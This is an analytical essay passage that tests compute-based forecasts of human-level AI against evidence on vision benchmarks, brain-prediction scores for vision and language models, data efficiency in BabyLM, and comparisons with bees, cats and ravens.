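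A harder test is to distort the pictures. Older tests used blur and noise, but models trained on web data have already seen many blurred and noisy pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions that are very unlikely to appear in training data, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. They asked 19 students and 58 models to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models did about as well as the best people on three of the distortions and far better on the other three. People still beat every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which redraws the picture in bent vertical lines.

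This comparison slightly favours the models, because Li and colleagues picked the best performer separately for each distortion and had three times as many models as people to pick from. Brief viewing and a fixed list of answers also suit a classifier better than a person. On the other hand, people have a lifetime of visual experience, and *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* cautions that it can be extremely hard to give both sides equivalent conditions. Even so, the result is a large change from a few years earlier, when people easily outperformed networks on unfamiliar distortions.

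Individual models do worse than the best score on each distortion suggests. One large network, trained with CLIP's method and then on ImageNet, recognised 99.8% of undistorted pictures but only 45% of the mosaics and 25% of the pictures with stickers. After further training on distorted pictures, it reached 81% on the mosaics and 67% on the pictures with stickers. The distorted pictures therefore contained enough information to identify the object, but the network had not learned to use it before the further training.

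Accuracy alone cannot reveal whether a model and a person find the same pictures difficult. Researchers measure this with error consistency. Suppose two observers each get 90% of the pictures right and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of the pictures and both wrong on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. Error consistency counts only the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most that was possible:

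error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers actually agree on 91% of the pictures, their error consistency is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues compared people with models and found scores of 0 to 0.4, about the same as for much older networks. The newer networks were far more accurate, but their mistakes were no more similar to people's.

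Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, studied how the similarity between human and model errors changes with difficulty. They grouped distorted pictures by how much each distortion reduced human accuracy, and left out those that people could identify only by guessing. Models that learn from pictures and text together, such as CLIP, had the most human-like errors overall, but no model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as one person's matched another's. Accuracy was a poor guide to how human-like a model's errors were. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, were usually more accurate on clear pictures than the older convolutional networks, but their errors on mildly distorted pictures were less like people's.

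Adversarial images, which are designed to fool networks, reveal a similar gap. An earlier study reported that people can often guess how a network will label images that look like nonsense. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed that study's data and ran five new experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and depended on the choice of images, and that some methods produced images on which there was no agreement at all.

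All these tests concern recognising the main object in a picture, but people use their eyes for much more. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 questions that people find easy, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Su, Lin and colleagues kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly and nobody could answer it without the picture. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three attempts. It scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart but only 27.5% on counting, where no other model did better.

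Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the 65.6% does not measure the share of ordinary visual tasks that AI has mastered. The benchmark does show that some tasks that are easy for people remain hard for models. Models are also weak on visual illusions and anomalies. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), people averaged 93.3% and the best model scored 69.2%.

These models are much newer and more capable than CLIP. If they still cannot count reliably, CLIP was well short of the human visual cortex as a whole, even though it was close to people at naming objects. That fits Cannell's ranking of CLIP below human vision. It fits less well with his expectation of human-level vision by about 2027, unless naming objects is enough to qualify as human-level vision.

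### Using a model to predict brain activity

Most neural tests of vision concern the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that helps primates recognise objects. It starts with V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, and continues through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, where many neurons respond to complex shapes and whole objects. A brain prediction score measures how well a model's activity predicts the activity in one of these areas. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, calculated the score for IT as follows:

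1. Take recordings from 168 electrodes in IT, made while monkeys looked at 2,560 pictures.
2. Run the same pictures through the model and record the activity of the units in one of its layers.
3. For 90% of the pictures, find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best matches the response at each electrode.
4. Use these weights to predict the responses to the other 10%, and calculate the correlation between prediction and measurement. Repeat this ten times with different pictures held back.
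5. Divide the result by the noise ceiling.

Researchers need a noise ceiling because a neuron's response to the same picture varies randomly from one viewing to the next, and even a perfect model could not predict this variation. They estimate the ceiling from how closely repeated measurements agree. If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the recordings, and noise would limit a perfect model to 0.8, the model's score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

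A high score means that a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units can extract much of the information that the neurons carry. The model may still compute this information differently from the brain. The score doesn't measure ability either, because some convolutional networks score quite well before any training, when they cannot recognise anything. Their layout, in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the picture, already makes their activity resemble that of visual neurons.

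The score also depends on the recordings. In a later study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) used eight sets of recordings from macaques and people. With the same simple fitting method, average scores ranged from 0.25 for one set of recordings from the human scalp to 0.80 for electrodes in macaque brains. Using more pictures to fit the weights raised the scores more than anything else they tried, even though it doesn't change the model. A single score therefore means little on its own, and comparisons are useful only when the recordings and the method are the same.

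Gokce and Schrimpf made such a comparison by training more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying their size, design and training data. They fitted one curve to the average brain prediction score across the four areas and another to behavioural similarity, meaning how closely a model's pattern of confusions between objects matches that of primates. With C as the training compute in FLOP, the curves are:

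- **Brain prediction score:** 0.48 − 0.55 × (C / 10^13)^−0.16
- **Behavioural similarity:** 1 − 1.4 × (C / 10^13)^−0.06

The first curve levels off at 0.48, while the second very slowly approaches a perfect score of 1. At CLIP's 10^21 FLOP, the curves give a brain prediction score of 0.45 and a behavioural similarity of 0.54. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for the human visual cortex, they give 0.47 and 0.69. A thousand times more computation would barely affect the brain prediction score but would make the model's confusions noticeably more like a primate's. These figures are rough, because Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

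The rise in behavioural similarity and the low error consistency that Li and colleagues found can both hold, because the two measures differ. A model can learn which kinds of object are easily confused without failing on the same individual pictures as a person, especially when the pictures have unusual distortions.

The experiment also shows why Cannell needed conditions on the kind of learning that counts toward P. Training on handwritten digits hardly improved the brain prediction score, however many digits were used, while training on varied photographs improved it a great deal. For a fixed amount of computation, it was best to use most of it to train on more pictures rather than to make the network larger.

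The plateau doesn't seem limited to one kind of recording or model. Gokce and colleagues found it in all eight sets of recordings, and models trained with CLIP's method reached about the same level as models trained on pictures alone. Training directly on brain recordings helped only slightly. For one network, it raised the average score from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

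Other researchers have found that scores fall as networks become more accurate on ImageNet. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks against recordings from IT in two monkeys and found that the networks most accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons' responses worse. Linsley and colleagues (2025) reported that the decline began at about 70% accuracy, where the best models explained roughly half of the variation in the responses.

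Whether scores level off or fall may depend on the choice of networks. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own, so they could isolate the effect of scale. Linsley and colleagues used published networks, which differ in many ways at once, and could not find any feature of the more accurate ones, such as size or type of training data, that explained the differences in their scores. The plateau is probably the better estimate of the effect of extra computation alone. Either way, brain prediction scores cannot be used to distinguish good vision models from excellent ones.

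The 2023 experiment also suggests a reason for the mismatch. The monkeys looked at different points in each picture, so the researchers could map which parts made the neurons respond. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and details that usually accompany faces, while highly accurate networks often responded strongly to the background. Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that help identify the object, and found that the most accurate networks relied on different parts, including backgrounds and watermarks.

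This difference comes at least partly from training. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to recognise objects while also giving weight to the parts people had marked. These networks predicted the neurons' activity better than any others. The standard designs could evidently learn more human-like vision, but ordinary training on labelled pictures did not produce it.

### Equal ability without the same mechanism

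One reply to this neural evidence is that Cannell's forecast requires AI systems to be as capable as brains, not to work in the same way. Carlsmith made a similar point about computation. A network that recognises birds as reliably as a monkey does has matched the monkey at that task, however its units work. The plateau in brain prediction scores is therefore not evidence that progress in AI vision has stopped.

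The reply is weaker against the evidence about errors and backgrounds. Cannell had direct evidence mainly for classification, and he assumed that networks' other visual skills would improve along with it. That assumption is safer if a network recognises a boat by its shape than if it has learned that boats appear on water. Unlike the background, the shape could also help the network count boats or follow one across a harbour. The poor results on counting suggest that classification can improve without these other skills, at least in current models.

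The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues have argued that researchers should not infer from a network's high accuracy that it processes images as people do. As *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* recounts, they called in 2023 for experiments that change one feature of a picture at a time and check whether people and networks react alike. That study varied the energy of the images, roughly the strength of the visual signal, and found the same pattern of behaviour in people and networks. The images themselves might produce this similarity without any shared mechanism. For Cannell's purposes, such experiments are useful mainly because researchers can use them to predict where a network will fail on untested tasks.

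### How much of the visual cortex recognises objects

The visual cortex also handles motion, depth, the position of objects and much else. It is therefore unfair to compare a network that only names objects with the whole of it. Cannell guessed that classification involves roughly 10% of the brain's vision neurons. Carlsmith used a range of 0.3% to 10% in his own estimate from image classifiers. Nobody has measured this share, and it makes a large difference to the comparison with CLIP:

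| Share of visual cortex counted | Owl monkey (operations) | CLIP's compute compared with monkey | Human (operations) | CLIP's compute compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10^21 | equal | 10^24 | 1/1,000 |
| 10% | 10^20 | 10 times as much | 10^23 | 1/100 |
| 0.3% | 3 × 10^18 | 300 times as much | 3 × 10^21 | 1/3 |

The equality between CLIP and the owl monkey in Cannell's table holds only if CLIP can do everything that the monkey's visual cortex does. If CLIP matches only the part that recognises objects, it used 10 to 300 times as much computation as the monkey did for the same task. If AI needed the same multiple for every other ability, matching a human brain would take 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 operations instead of 10^25.

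However, the behavioural tests suggest that networks like CLIP are about as good as *people* at recognising objects in clear photographs, so the human columns are the better comparison for that task. In those columns, the result is reversed and CLIP uses between a third and a hundredth as much computation as the human brain. Applying this ratio to the whole brain would lower the requirement to between 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 operations. The same network can therefore lead to estimates more than four orders of magnitude apart, depending on which brain it is judged to match and how much of that brain is counted.

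The idea of a share is also a simplification, because the V1 neurons that detect edges help with recognition, motion and depth. A network that only names objects still has to detect edges, so a fair share would include this early work and might be well above 10%. Adding another skill to a network would then take fewer resources than building that skill from nothing. But some skills need different training. Gokce and colleagues tested only still pictures, and they point out that models trained on video can be better at predicting activity in the brain areas that respond to motion.

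A better test would use one network that can recognise objects, judge depth, follow movement and guide action as well as an owl monkey. Researchers could then compare its training compute with the lifetime compute of the monkey's whole visual cortex, without guessing what share of that compute each task uses.

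## Comparing language models with the brain's language areas

Cannell thought language allowed a more direct comparison than vision. GPT-3 and Chinchilla used 3 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 operations, close to his estimate of 10^24 for the human language areas. In his view, such models had mastered grammar and much of the meaning of human language. They still lacked long-term memory, coherence and general reasoning, but he argued that people depend on other parts of the brain for those, such as the hippocampus, which forms new memories, and the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. He expected AI to reach human-level language around 2024, give or take three years.

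The 10^24 figure for the language areas is a tenth of the whole brain's total, and that share is a rough choice. Neuroscientists usually locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of nonsense words. The areas that respond more to sentences, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, form the language network. Holding a conversation also requires other areas, because people need to hear, speak and know something about the subject. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) found that language models helped predict responses in many areas on both sides of the brain. One could defend a share as low as a few percent or as high as several tens of percent.

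The shortcut of scaling up from a language model to the whole brain depends on what share of the brain is assigned to the language areas. If GPT-3 is equivalent to the language areas, a 10% share puts the whole brain at 3 × 10^24 operations, a 3% share at 10^25, and a 30% share at 10^24.

### Predicting brain activity from language models

Cannell wrote that for some tasks the stronger language models already predicted 100% of the explainable variation in brain activity. That result comes from Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, who tested 43 models on three sets of recordings:

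- Ten people read short passages, one sentence at a time, in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.
- Five people read 52 sentences, one word at a time, while electrodes recorded directly from their brains.
- Five people listened to eight stories of about five minutes each in an fMRI scanner.

Schrimpf and colleagues calculated brain prediction scores the same way researchers do for vision. The best model overall was GPT-2 XL, a predecessor of GPT-3. It scored close to 100% on the passages and sentences but only 32% on the stories.

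The noise ceilings were low, at 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82 for electrodes in the part of a monkey's brain that recognises objects. A score of 100% on the passages therefore means a correlation of about 0.32 between predicted and measured activity. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so GPT-2 XL explained about 10% of the variation in the passage recordings and 3% in the sentence recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues treated the rest as noise, but cleaner recordings might contain a good deal that GPT-2 XL cannot predict.

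GPT-2 XL scored 100% with only 1.5 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-3, but nobody claims that it equalled the language areas. Schrimpf and colleagues described such models as "far from human-level performance" on the hardest problems of language understanding. As with vision, brain prediction scores can reach their limit long before a model matches human ability, so forecasters cannot use them to estimate how much computation it takes to match the brain.

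Cannell also used these experiments to argue that brains and language models may learn language in much the same way. Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that predicted the next word better had higher brain prediction scores (a correlation of 0.44), while performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, was not correlated with these scores. They inferred that the language areas may also be optimised to predict words. If so, it is more reasonable to compare brains and language models by computation alone.

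Caucheteux and King tested this idea on far more people. They used recordings of 102 adults who read isolated Dutch sentences, once in an fMRI scanner and once under MEG, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They trained their own small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and tested them at 100 points during training to separate the effects of learning from those of network design. How well a network predicted words mattered more for its brain prediction score than its size, layout or amount of training. The correlation between word prediction and brain prediction score was 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI.

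Among networks trained to predict the next word, however, the most accurate did not have the highest brain scores. The fMRI score peaked in networks that guessed 32% of words correctly, and the MEG score peaked at 43%. Both scores were lower in the most accurate networks, which guessed 46% correctly. The scores were also small, with correlations of about 0.05 for fMRI and 0.04 for MEG before correction for noise. But other people's brain responses did not predict a person's activity much better.

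Both groups found that even untrained networks, whose parameters are random, can partly predict brain recordings. Untrained GPT-2 XL averaged about 51% across the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used. In the Dutch experiment, random networks had an average correlation of about 0.02 in fMRI, well above chance. A network with random parameters has not learned any language, so at least part of these scores must come from something simpler than knowledge of language.

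### Simpler explanations for the scores

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, reanalysed the three sets of recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026). They traced much of the original result to how Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the data. Schrimpf's team had assigned sentences at random to the fitting and testing sets, so sentences from one passage often ended up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings. A model can therefore score well just by representing neighbouring sentences in a similar way.

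To demonstrate this, Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model with no information about words. It gave similar values to sentences close together in a passage and unrelated values to sentences from different passages. With the random division, the dummy predicted brain activity as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three sets of recordings. When the team held back whole passages for testing, the dummy's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed above zero, so the random division did not account for all of its success.

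The team had already examined what was left in an earlier paper. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, added simple features one at a time and measured how much of GPT-2 XL's predictive power they could reproduce in the two experiments with passages:

| Features included | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
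| The above, plus the meanings of individual words | 81% | 90% |
| The above, plus the right sense of ambiguous words | 86% | 93% |
| The above, plus the grammatical structure of the sentence | 90% | 98% |

Most of the match in these recordings can therefore be reproduced without any understanding of how words combine. In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence alone reproduced 82% of the match. On the stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance. Sentence length and word position also explained nearly everything untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. The network receives each word's position as part of its input, and when researchers add up its activity over a sentence, longer sentences give larger totals.

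The evidence that models better at predicting words are also better at predicting brain activity has also weakened. Hadidi and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the two abilities when they held out whole passages for testing and compared only models that take context into account. Their finding removes one piece of Cannell's evidence for the claim that brains and language models learn in the same way, but it doesn't overturn the result of Caucheteux and King, who used different recordings.

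Hadidi and colleagues limit their criticism. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had divided the data at random. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that predict words better have higher scores. A feature that tracks position may also pick up some real language processing, because activity in many of the electrodes rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning.

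In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied much stricter controls to three sets of recordings. The models had to predict the recordings better than random numbers, time-shifted copies of their own activity and several other substitutes, and also pass further tests. None of 146 combined results passed. But even before the controls were applied, predictions correlated positively with recordings in only 35 of 414 comparisons. Because the analysis detected so little to begin with, it is weak evidence about studies that detected more. Jia does not conclude that language models can never resemble brains.

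On the other side, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models altered to remove the information that predicts brain activity while keeping their general ability to model text. These models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than comparison models that kept the information. This suggests that the overlap with the brain includes something useful for language, though losing track of word positions would probably also make a model worse. An overview from September 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, still calls language models the best available models of the language network and repeats the figure of nearly 100%.

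The recordings support the conclusion that brains and language models represent some of the same information, especially about word meanings. They don't establish that GPT-3 or any other model equals the language areas. An argument that one does has to depend mainly on how well the model uses language.

### What happens as models grow

If more computation steadily moved networks toward the brain's way of handling language, larger models should resemble the brain more closely, and by some measures they do. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that as models get larger, and as they receive more of the preceding text, they predict brain activity better and the order of their layers matches the order of the brain's responses to a word more closely.

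Most people process language mainly in the left half of the brain. Early, small language models predicted activity equally well in both halves, but larger models predict the left half better, which is another sign of convergence. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), this difference appears during training when a model learns to produce grammatical text, and does not follow the model's progress on tests of knowledge and understanding.

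By another measure, larger models resemble people less. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it, so unexpected words have high surprisal. People read surprising words more slowly, and researchers can use a model's surprisal to predict reading times or brain activity. Surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* notes, and *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same for fMRI recordings. This is probably because large models are trained on far more text than anyone could read, so they give high probability to words that would surprise a person.

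These results can all be true, because a model's internal activity may carry more of the information that a brain uses even as the model becomes better than people at predicting the next word. Good word prediction therefore doesn't fully explain the resemblance between models and brains. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found similar results for Chinese, English and French, but the layers that best predicted brain activity were not the ones that best predicted words.

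### The gap in data

Language models learn from far more language than people do. Cannell estimated that a person takes in about 3 billion words by age 30, or 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). He put Chinchilla's training data at 10^12 tokens, about 170 times as much, and GPT-3's at half of Chinchilla's.

Cannell's estimate for people is very generous. Three billion words in 30 years is 100 million a year, or 285 a minute for sixteen hours a day. It is that high because he included people's internal monologue, and silent thoughts may be good practice but bring in no new information. Elsewhere in the same essay he put an adult's total at roughly a billion tokens. Children need even less to become fluent. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, say that they can acquire language from under 100 million words, which is 200 million tokens at Cannell's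 rate of two per word. The ratios are then as follows:

| Human learner | Tokens | Chinchilla (10^12 tokens) | A model trained on 10^13 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult of 30, including internal monologue | 6 × 10^9 | 170 times as much | 1,700 times as much |
| Adult, Cannell's lower figure | 10^9 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| Child who has learned the language | under 2 × 10^8 | over 5,000 times | over 50,000 times |

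The brain learns from much less text than GPT-3, but this doesn't necessarily undermine Cannell's comparison, because P counts operations and the brain performs more of them per token. By his figures, the language areas perform about 1.7 × 10^14 operations per token, nearly 300 times the 6 × 10^11 used in GPT-3's training, so the two totals are similar.

But Cannell also required a learner's capacity to be roughly proportional to its data, and the language areas fail that condition if words are their only data. He gave them a capacity of 10^14 bits, while 6 billion tokens contain only about 6 × 10^10 bits. He replied that the language areas also receive signals from the rest of the brain, including what a person sees and hears. If they receive as much per neuron as other areas, their data comes to 10^15 bits. By that count, a person has 100 times as much data as Chinchilla, rather than 1/170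 as much.

The reply is partly right. A child who hears the word "dog" while looking at a dog learns something that is hard to get from text. However, the number of bits greatly overstates how much vision helps, since one moment of vision is much like the next and most of what people see has nothing to do with what they are hearing. Children born blind also become fluent speakers. The range from 6 × 10^10 to 10^15 is also so wide that almost any capacity would fit within it.

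A better way to judge the gap is to train networks on as few words as a child hears. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to do this with at most 10 million or 100 million words. The first round drew more than 30 entries. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winners, which used a design called LTG-BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. One of the main tests, BLiMP, measures grammar, usually by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one.

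More recent rounds also allow no more than ten passes through the text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that they set no limit on computation, so an entrant could in principle use more operations per word, as the brain does. In the 2025 round, the best entries in some categories beat those of earlier years. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) found that training compute did not fully explain which models did well, and that new designs and training objectives worked best. The 2026 round, which Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, adds Dutch and Chinese.

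Training these small models takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so even a model with a billion parameters would use only about 10^19 operations for ten passes through 100 million words. That is a hundred-thousandth of Cannell's figure for the language areas. Either networks learn grammar with far less computation than brains do, or grammar is a small part of what the language areas learn. In both cases, grammatical output is weak evidence that a model has matched the language areas.

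The results also suggest that networks do not need trillions of words to learn the rules of a language. They seem to need most of that text to learn other things, such as facts, writing styles and ways of solving problems. People learn many of these things from much less text, and Warstadt and colleagues note that large models still fall short of people on many tests despite the extra data. This gap matters more for AGI than the one in grammar, because many jobs depend on knowledge that appears in few texts.

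*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models trained on 100 million words, roughly the amount a child encounters, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. That experiment also divided its data at random. Under the same conditions, the dummy model, which learned from no text, did about as well as a fully trained GPT-2 XL, so Hadidi and colleagues argue that the score is no evidence of human-like learning.

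### Language without the rest of cognition

Cannell's division of labour between the language areas and the rest of the brain has good support. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) explains that the language network responds strongly when people read or listen, but not when they work with numbers, interpret other people's actions or do nonverbal tasks about what others are thinking. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew a matching distinction for AI between formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence, which is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. Language models have good formal competence, but their functional competence is uneven.

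This helps Cannell explain why GPT-3 wrote fluently but reasoned badly. If the language areas are a tenth of the brain and do little reasoning, though, he can't infer from a model matching them that it would also match the other nine tenths.

Language models do more than the brain's language areas do. People write down the results of their calculations, plans and arguments, so a network that learns to predict text has to learn some of the skills behind them. Models even learn pragmatic inference, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, which researchers had considered a precondition for learning language. A model's training compute therefore goes toward abilities that depend on several brain regions in people, and comparing all of it with the language areas alone makes the model look less efficient than it is.

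It is harder to tell how much of those other abilities can be learned from text. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined which brain responses to stories GPT-2 XL failed to predict, and found that they mostly involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training on data about these subjects improved the predictions, so part of the gap came from what the model had learned rather than its design. Models released since GPT-3 are also much better at reasoning.

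A person can remember a conversation for years after hearing it once, an ability that depends on the hippocampus. GPT-3's parameters were fixed after training, so it could use new information only while that information remained in the text it was processing. Ten times as much training would have improved its parameters, but they would still have been fixed afterward. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage suggests that much larger models kept this limitation. To add long-term memory, developers need to change how the system stores what it learns, and the computation that Cannell counted for the language areas can't be used to predict how long that will take.

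## Comparing AI systems with whole animals

A cat has a hippocampus and a prefrontal cortex as well as a visual cortex, so when Cannell compared an AI system with a whole cat, he could no longer attribute the system's failings to a brain region it was never meant to match. Whole animals also offer a direct check on his method, because he used it to estimate what AI should already have achieved. He thought AI systems at least as intelligent as cats should probably exist by 2022, and systems as intelligent as ravens might.

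The most careful comparison of this kind concerns a much smaller brain.

### Honeybees and image classifiers

In *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (2021), Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested a claim from Bio Anchors that vision models are about as capable as bees and use a similar amount of computation. Shor chose few-shot classification, in which a learner sorts new pictures into categories after seeing only one or a few examples of each. The main reason was that researchers had already tested both bees and networks on this kind of task. Learning a new category quickly also seemed more relevant to advanced AI than a skill such as arithmetic, at which people use a few quadrillion times more computation than a desktop computer.

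The bee results came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. Each visit to their maze went as follows:

1. The bee flew into the first chamber and saw a sample picture.
2. It flew through a hole into a second chamber. From there it could see four pictures on the far wall of a third chamber, each with a tube beside it.
3. The tube beside the matching picture led to sugar solution. The first tube the bee landed on counted as its answer.

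During three days of training, each bee earned about 80 rewards for finding a picture identical to the sample. Zhang and colleagues then changed the task, so that the correct picture was a different one from the same category (star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes). The bees had not been trained to match categories, but they chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had also scored about 60% at matching identical pictures, which suggests that their eyesight limited them more than their ability to learn. Shor estimated that each picture looked to the bees like an image of only 20 × 20 pixels.

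For the AI system, Shor used a network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. Given one example of each of five categories, it classified 32 × 32 pixel images with 72.8% accuracy. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five options instead of four. Other networks reached about 90% on the same test, but Shor picked the one whose score was closest to the bees' to make the comparison mainly about computation.

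To estimate the bee's computation, Shor borrowed Carlsmith's figures for human neurons:

1. The bee's 10^9 synapses each receive about 0.3 signals per second, and each signal takes about 10 FLOP to model. That makes 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s.
2. Working out when each of its 10^6 neurons fires takes about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^10 FLOP/s in all.
3. The mushroom bodies, which do much of a bee's visual processing and learning, contain about a third of its neurons. Their share of the total is about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s.
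4. If a choice takes five seconds, the bee uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to make it.

The five-second figure is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues reported only enough for Shor to work out that a whole visit lasted less than 30 seconds. Shor estimated that the network used about 2 × 10^7 FLOP per picture by scaling down a published figure for a larger network of the same type. The bee therefore used about 1,000 times as much computation as the network, which was somewhat more accurate.

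These numbers cover a single choice, whereas Cannell's P covers learning, so the result bears on his argument only indirectly.

Shor acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to the bees, because the network could only classify pictures, while a bee also has to fly, navigate and find food with the same brain. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the study, added that a bee that lands on the wrong tube may want to do something else. A bee could recognise the right picture 90% of the time and still go to it only 60% of the time. Shah also suspected that bees could handle a wider variety of pictures than the network. Another reader remembered bees as being poor with abstract shapes, but Shor knew of an experiment in which they sorted abstract figures by symmetry with about 85% accuracy.

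Allowing for all this, Shah cut the network's advantage from 1,000-fold to about 20-fold, and called the new figure a wild guess. Carlsmith estimated that 0.3% to 10% of the human visual cortex classifies images, which offers a rough check on Shah's guess. If the same range applies to the bee's mushroom bodies, the network's advantage is between 3-fold and 100-fold, and Shah's guess is near the middle.

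The bees were much better at learning from few examples. They learned the matching rule in about 80 rewarded visits and then applied it to categories, whereas the network had practised on orders of magnitude more tasks of this kind. The bees did no better on flowers than on the other pictures, even though they might have already known something about flowers from evolution or foraging. The network needed less computation for each choice, but there is no agreed way to weigh that against the bees' need for far less practice.

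When Shor put the 1,000-fold advantage into the Bio Anchors model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor thought the evidence too uncertain to justify such a big change and suggested 2045 instead. Shah also arrived at about 2045, using his 20-fold figure. Shor took the 1,000-fold result as modest support for basing forecasts on brains at all, since a much larger mismatch would have made such forecasts look hopeless. That is fair, but three orders of magnitude count as rough agreement only because estimates of brain computation are so uncertain. The result also fits Cannell's view that AI reached the level of honeybee vision around 2012, give or take three years, but it is not evidence that a network could control the rest of a bee's behavior.

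### Minecraft, cats and ravens

Cannell compared larger animals with VPT, a Minecraft-playing AI that OpenAI released in 2022. Minecraft players dig up materials and turn them into tools and buildings. OpenAI first trained VPT to imitate people, using 70,000 hours of video, and then trained it further with rewards. It learned to make diamond tools, which takes a long chain of steps. Cannell thought that a raven playing Minecraft probably couldn't do this without rewards for the steps along the way, and that a cat would be even less likely to succeed. He concluded that VPT's intelligence was in many respects between a cat's and a raven's.

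Cannell had first made a stronger claim, that VPT played as well as trained or expert humans. Shah, who helped run a competition in which entrants could adapt VPT to new Minecraft tasks, called this "wildly false". He pointed out that if Cannell were right, somebody was almost certain to win one of the competition's hardest prizes that year. Cannell read the rules, put the chance of anyone winning that prize at about 20%, and withdrew the claim. He admitted that it had also contradicted his own model, since VPT's training compute was 1/200 of his estimate for a human.

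Shah still put VPT well below a cat. He suspected that it had memorised the strategies people use most often in Minecraft and was not particularly good at planning. Cannell agreed that VPT didn't invent its own strategies. But he thought cats were not much good at that either, and he pointed out that people learn a lot of Minecraft from YouTube.

To compare VPT and a cat on more equal terms, Cannell proposed a thought experiment about a realistic game in which the player is a cat. OpenAI's method would be trained on a large collection of video from cameras on real cats' heads, with estimates of how the cats were moving. Cannell thought this could produce a good player, because a cat's life consists mostly of moving around, ambushing and hunting, and needs less planning and tool use than Minecraft. Shah replied that simulations are usually far less varied than the real world, and that if this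 one were as varied, he didn't expect the method to match a cat on VPT's budget. Cannell answered that many house cats see little more than the inside of one house.

Cannell acknowledged that the cat game might take ten times as much compute as VPT, which would be about 250 times a cat's lifetime compute. If a network needs that much more compute than a cat to play the part of one, the two are far from equal.

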